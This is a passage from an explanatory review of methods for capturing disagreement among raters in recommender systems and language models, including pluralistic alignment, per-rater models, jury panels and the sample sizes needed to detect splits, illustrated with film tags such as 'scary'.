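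Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, gave two older versions of ChatGPT lists of films, books or music that people had liked and asked for 50 recommendations per list. The GPT-4 version matched or beat conventional recommenders and balanced novelty with diversity. Both versions did especially well for new users, about whom a system knows little. These results count against the idea that language models push everyone towards the same few hits. However, they kept only items with at least ten interactions and ignored recommendations from outside the dataset, so the test left out the most obscure items. They also didn't examine users with minority tastes separately.

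Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, asked people how well language models had described their musical taste. Three models wrote short descriptions of what 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer liked, each based on 15 of the person's most played tracks. The participants rated how well each description fitted them, from 1 to 7. Some of the descriptions were about other people, but the participants didn't know which. They rated the descriptions based on their own listening higher.

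How mainstream someone's taste was did not significantly relate to these ratings. People with narrow tastes were happier with their descriptions than people with broad ones, presumably because 15 tracks better represent a narrow taste. But descriptions based on more rap got lower ratings with all three models, and descriptions based on more metal got higher ones, even after Sguerra and colleagues adjusted for the listeners' usual genres and age. Rap is popular, so if the result holds beyond one company's staff, the people whom a language model describes badly may not be the ones with unusual tastes, and a developer who checks only for popularity bias would miss them.

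None of these studies tested a representation trained on tag ratings. Kumar and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone chose a worse film because of their models. The recommender studies show that personalisation doesn't reliably protect people whom a system serves badly, which weakens one reply to the argument. But most of them measure whether people like popular things, not whether they agree with others about what is funny or scary. Someone who watches only blockbusters can still disagree with most people about which ones are funny, and a measure like ΔGAP would count that person as mainstream.

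## Ways to represent more than one opinion

A recommender that stores a single value for how funny each film is can't tell Nora which films she would find funnier than *Annie Hall*, even if it learns from her star ratings. The simplest change is to store the spread of the ratings as well as their average. Suppose five people rate how scary two films are, giving *The Ring* 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 and *Scream* 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Both films average 3.4, but their standard deviations are 2.2 and 0.5. With both numbers, a program can distinguish a film that divides viewers from one that nearly everyone finds moderately scary.

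Distributional preference learning estimates such spreads from comparisons, and a website could show them, for example by blurring the end of the bar for "scary". But the spread doesn't help much with choosing a film. A viewer who is more afraid of killers than of ghosts would learn that people disagree about *The Ring*, but not which side she is likely to take. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Jury Learning* that designers of software that has to make decisions usually need to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people do.

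### Three kinds of pluralism

What a system should store depends on how it is meant to handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible aims. Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers, and is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population gives it.

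Suppose two thirds of viewers find *The Ring* scarier than *The Silence of the Lambs*, and someone asks a model whether it is.

| Kind of pluralism | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| Overton | Yes for most people who fear ghosts, no for most people who fear killers |
| Steerable | No, if the user has said that killers frighten her more |
| Distributional | Yes two thirds of the time, no one third of the time |

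The Overton answer is useful in a conversation, but not in a program that must either show or hide a film. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include any answer that "significant swaths of the population" would agree with, and warn that a badly drawn window creates false balance. For example, a model needn't mention the rare person who finds *School of Rock* scarier than *The Shining*.

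Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest two scores for answers that present a range of views. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the model's listed views that people actually hold. If people hold four views and the model lists five, three of which people hold, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. An earlier system produced a range of views by merging the answers of several models, each specialised in one community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce the range by itself.

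The distributional answer suits a researcher who wants to simulate an audience. For a single viewer it is a worse guess than the majority's answer, unless the model states the shares instead of sampling one answer in proportion to them. A model can match the shares for a whole population and still make large errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option, and a model predicts the reverse. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 points.

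Steerable pluralism comes closest to what someone choosing a film needs. It requires information about people as well as films, and researchers have tried several ways of getting it.

### Predicting each rater separately

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept each rater's answers separate throughout training. A shared part of their model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each rater turns those numbers into a prediction of that rater's answer. Everyone's answers train the shared part, so predictions for a rater who labelled few texts still benefit from the other raters' answers. If an application needs one answer, the model takes a majority vote of its predictions.

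The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had judged whether posts were hate speech, each rating about 4,800 posts on average. The researchers used the F1 score, which is 100 for a model that finds every hateful post and raises no false alarms. Keeping the raters separate improved even the prediction of the majority's view. The new model scored 59.5 on the majority's labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained only on those labels. It scored 63.2 on the individual raters' answers. Training it took two minutes longer than the ordinary model's 20.5 minutes, while training a complete model for each rater took 158 minutes and gave worse results.

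This method needs many answers from each rater. On a second dataset, in which 82 raters labelled emotions in Reddit posts, it beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed the 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better than the ordinary model on four of the six, though mostly by less than the variation between training runs. The Tag Genome's film raters gave an average of about 75 usable scores each, spread over 1,084 tags, so a typical rater has scored few films, if any, for "scary".

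### Choosing a panel of simulated raters

Gordon and colleagues' method can work with fewer answers per person. Their model combines information about a text, the individual rater and the groups the rater belongs to, such as women or liberals. A user specifies a panel, for example six women and six men. The program draws raters who fit the description, predicts how each would score the text, and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median panel's result.

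They used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. There were 17,280 raters, and most had scored only 20 comments. These were the average errors in predicting a rater's score for a new comment:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| One prediction for everyone | 0.90 |
| Knows the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| Knows the rater's groups and identity | 0.61 |

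Most of the improvement came from differences between people in the same groups, and less than a third came from knowing which groups they belonged to. The full model's errors were also more equal across groups. Its average error was 0.65 for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the ordinary model.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design their own panels, to see whether the choice of panel matters. The 16 panels they could analyse reversed an average of 14% of the ordinary model's decisions, particularly on comments that had divided the original raters. This is also a weakness of the method, because a company could pick a panel that gives the answers it wants. Gordon and colleagues recommend that companies publish who is on their panels. Another weakness is that the raters on a panel never see the new comment, so when the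 model is wrong, it attributes opinions to real people who don't hold them.

A film site could help parents by filling such a panel with people whose star ratings show they dislike horror. But the model would have little evidence of what these people find scary, since they have watched few horror films.

### Grouping similar films or similar people

Another way to cope with scarce ratings is to pool those of similar items. *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called CrowdOpinion. It groups texts with similar wording, similar spreads of answers or both, and gives every text in a group the same combined spread. A second model then learns to predict that spread from a text. On all six of the paper's datasets, the best version predicted the spread of answers better than a model trained without pooling, though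 on two of them the gain was slight. It made little difference whether texts were grouped by wording or by answers.

Pooling scores from similar films is attractive for the Tag Genome because most films have only one rater per tag. Twenty similar slasher films with one score each would give a pool of twenty scores for "scary". But with one rater per film, the pool can't show whether viewers disagree about each film or the films themselves differ. If ten of the scores are 5 and ten are 1, every film might divide viewers, or everyone might agree that ten of the films are terrifying and ten are tame.

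Pooling raters avoids this problem but requires them to have judged the same things. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each pair of raters agreed on the texts both had labelled. It then sorted the raters into groups that tended to agree and trained a model on each group's answers. Unlike the panels, this method requires no personal information, only an anonymous number for each rater. The study used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, emotions and whether a text is positive or negative.

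Fifteen of these datasets had enough raters to group. Combining the groups' models by majority vote beat a model trained on majority labels in 11 of the 15. It also beat a set of separate models for each rater in 11, though not exactly the same 11. However, Belay and colleagues scored every method on how well it matched the majority's label, so their results show that grouping raters is an efficient way to predict the majority, but not that it preserves minority opinions.

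### How well models now predict individuals

The best recent comparison is a 2025 competition, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe. LeWiDi stands for Learning with Disagreements. Teams had to predict how raters' answers to a question would be distributed, and also what each rater would answer. These are the results for individual raters, alongside a simple baseline that always gave the most common answer in the training data:

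| Task | Raters | Baseline's error | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a reply ironic? | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| How sarcastic is a reply, from 1 to 6? | 872 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| How similar in meaning are two questions, from −5 to 5? | 4 | 36.2% | 8.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |

For the two scales, the error is the average distance between the predicted score and the rater's score, as a share of the scale's length. The systems did much better than the baseline on the last two tasks, where the same four people had answered nearly every item and explained their answers in writing. On irony, only the winning team beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, and the baseline came fifth overall out of eleven entries. Some of the gains come from using the text, which the baseline ignores, rather than from information about the rater.

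*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning system, a fine-tuned language model that received as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit in its prompt. The second-place system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a language model ten earlier answers from each rater. The three best teams all predicted individual answers first and added them up to get the distribution, so the two tasks don't seem to require different methods.

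Raters' earlier answers helped the winning system much more than demographic information, which made almost no difference. Some smaller models did benefit from knowing raters' nationality and ethnicity. Language models have improved a lot since 2025, so newer ones may score better, but they would still need some evidence about the person. A film site could get this by asking new users to compare a few films they have seen. All the raters in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well the systems work for someone new.

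### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

It is cheaper to skip the raters and tell a language model to answer as, say, an older viewer who dislikes horror. Models that imitate groups tend to flatten the differences within them, and Wu and Bodhwani call a group label on its own weak evidence of what the group thinks. They propose a test of whether the instruction helps:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(Pₛ, P_H).

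P_H is the distribution of the group's real answers, P₀ is the model's distribution without the instruction, Pₛ is its distribution with the instruction, and D is a measure of distance. Suppose 60% of older viewers find *The Ring* scarier than *The Silence of the Lambs*. A model gives this answer 75% of the time by default and 30% of the time when instructed to answer as an older viewer. The distances from the real figure are 15 and 30 points, so Δ is 15 − 30 = −15. The instruction changed the model's answers by 45 points and made them less accurate.

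The test needs real answers from the group, which removes much of the saving. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions that different groups answer the same way. If older and younger viewers both find *The Shining* scarier than *School of Rock*, a model that produces different answers for the two groups shows a difference that doesn't exist.

### A tag score for each user

None of these tests involved film tags. The equivalent task for tags is predicting how strongly a tag applies to a film for a particular user. Kotkov and colleagues call this personalised tag relevance prediction, but set it aside.

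Gordon and colleagues' design would suit this task well because they borrowed part of it from recommender systems. A film and a tag would replace the comment, and star ratings could supply some of the information about the user. The system would then store one value of "funny" for *Annie Hall* and could predict another for Nora.

Such a system can be tested on ratings left out of its training. When several people rate a film for the same tag, even the best single value misses their scores by about 0.57 points on average. A system with a smaller average error on the left-out ratings would have learned something about the individual raters. But it might have learned only who tends to give high scores, so it would also have to predict which of two films a person finds scarier.

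### How many raters it takes to find a split

All the methods that use ratings depend on having enough of them. One rater can't reveal a split, and two give little information about its size. Two randomly chosen raters disagree 42% of the time if people divide 70 to 30 over which of two films is scarier, and 50% of the time if people divide evenly.

A standard formula gives the number of raters needed to tell a real majority from an even split. Let p be the true share of people who choose the more popular film. For a test that wrongly reports a majority 5% of the time when there is none, and finds a real one 80% of the time, the number is roughly

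n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

For a 70–30 split, the top of the fraction is (0.98 + 0.385)², or about 1.86, and the bottom is 0.04, so the answer is about 47 raters. Closer splits need many more:

| True split | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 80–20 | 20 |
| 70–30 | 47 |
| 60–40 | 194 |

The 82 films in the "scary" list make 3,321 pairs, so asking 47 people about every pair would take about 156,000 answers, three times as many as all the film tag ratings. Having the same 47 people score each film would be far cheaper, because 3,854 scores would be enough to work out how each person orders every pair, apart from ties. At an assumed 10 cents per score, that would cost about $385 for "scary" and $12,400 for all 38 film adjectives. Finding 47 people who have seen all 82 films would be harder, and the group would probably include few people who avoid horror.

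A 70–30 split could still be a mixture of disagreement and random error, so some raters would have to answer again later to help separate the two. Comparing groups also requires more raters. Three age groups, each divided into people who like horror and people who don't, would require 282 raters across six groups. With smaller samples, percentages can seem more precise than they are. If seven out of ten older viewers in a sample find *The Ring* scarier, a website might report that 70% of older viewers do, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. Wu and Bodhwani suggest that researchers report the size of each group and combine data from small groups with data from larger ones.

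### Recording who gave each answer

Newer chatbot datasets record more about the people who gave the feedback. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links each participant's profile to that person's feedback on particular conversations, so researchers can check whose preferences a model has learned and whether people with the same profile disagree.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, argues that the usual ways of collecting preferences can't teach a model certain preferences at all. One reason is that people can only choose among the answers they see. If a survey asks which of two films is scarier but includes only ghost films, nobody can show that they find films about killers scarier, however many people take part and however well the dataset describes them.

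Detailed records create a privacy risk. Gordon and colleagues note that attackers could recover sensitive details about raters, such as their sexual orientation, from a dataset or by linking it to other records. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues add that raters may not want anyone to connect them with their judgements of hate speech. Opinions about horror films are less sensitive, but linking tag ratings to a long history of star ratings would make people easier to identify. Weerasooriya and colleagues also warn that a method for finding marginalised opinions can help someone censor them.

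Group records can encourage stereotyping too. If women in a dataset score films slightly higher for "scary" on average, a system that knows only a user's gender will give every woman the same adjustment. Gordon and colleagues' results suggest that this adjustment would miss most of what makes people's answers differ. Asking users about a few films would probably be more accurate and wouldn't require them to reveal their gender.

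### Telling users whose ratings they are

The easiest measure is to publish who rated each item and how much they agreed. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues ask researchers to release each rater's answers separately, in anonymous form and with the raters' consent. GroupLens already does this for the tag ratings, so anyone could add the number of raters and the spread of their scores to each value. For example, "Scary: 4 out of 5" would become "Scary: 4 out of 5, from one MovieLens user". Of the film-tag pairs that people rated, 85% were rated by only one user.

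This would answer much of Kumar and colleagues' complaint that people who use the representations should be aware of their bias. A developer who reads that a value comes from one person is unlikely to treat it as a fact, or even as a majority opinion. A viewer will benefit only if the website shows her the same information.

Documentation is less helpful once a language model has trained on the ratings. The model gives a score for "scary" without any record of whose ratings affected it, and much of the score may come from reviews in its earlier training data. The developer would also have to test the finished model against people's answers. Asking 47 people about each of 100 pairs of films would take 4,700 answers, or $470 at the same assumed price, and would show how often the model matches the majority and whose answers it matches poorly.

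Even then, the viewer who is afraid of killers would know only that the ranking may not suit her. The site would need information about her to predict whether *The Silence of the Lambs* would frighten her more than *The Ring*.
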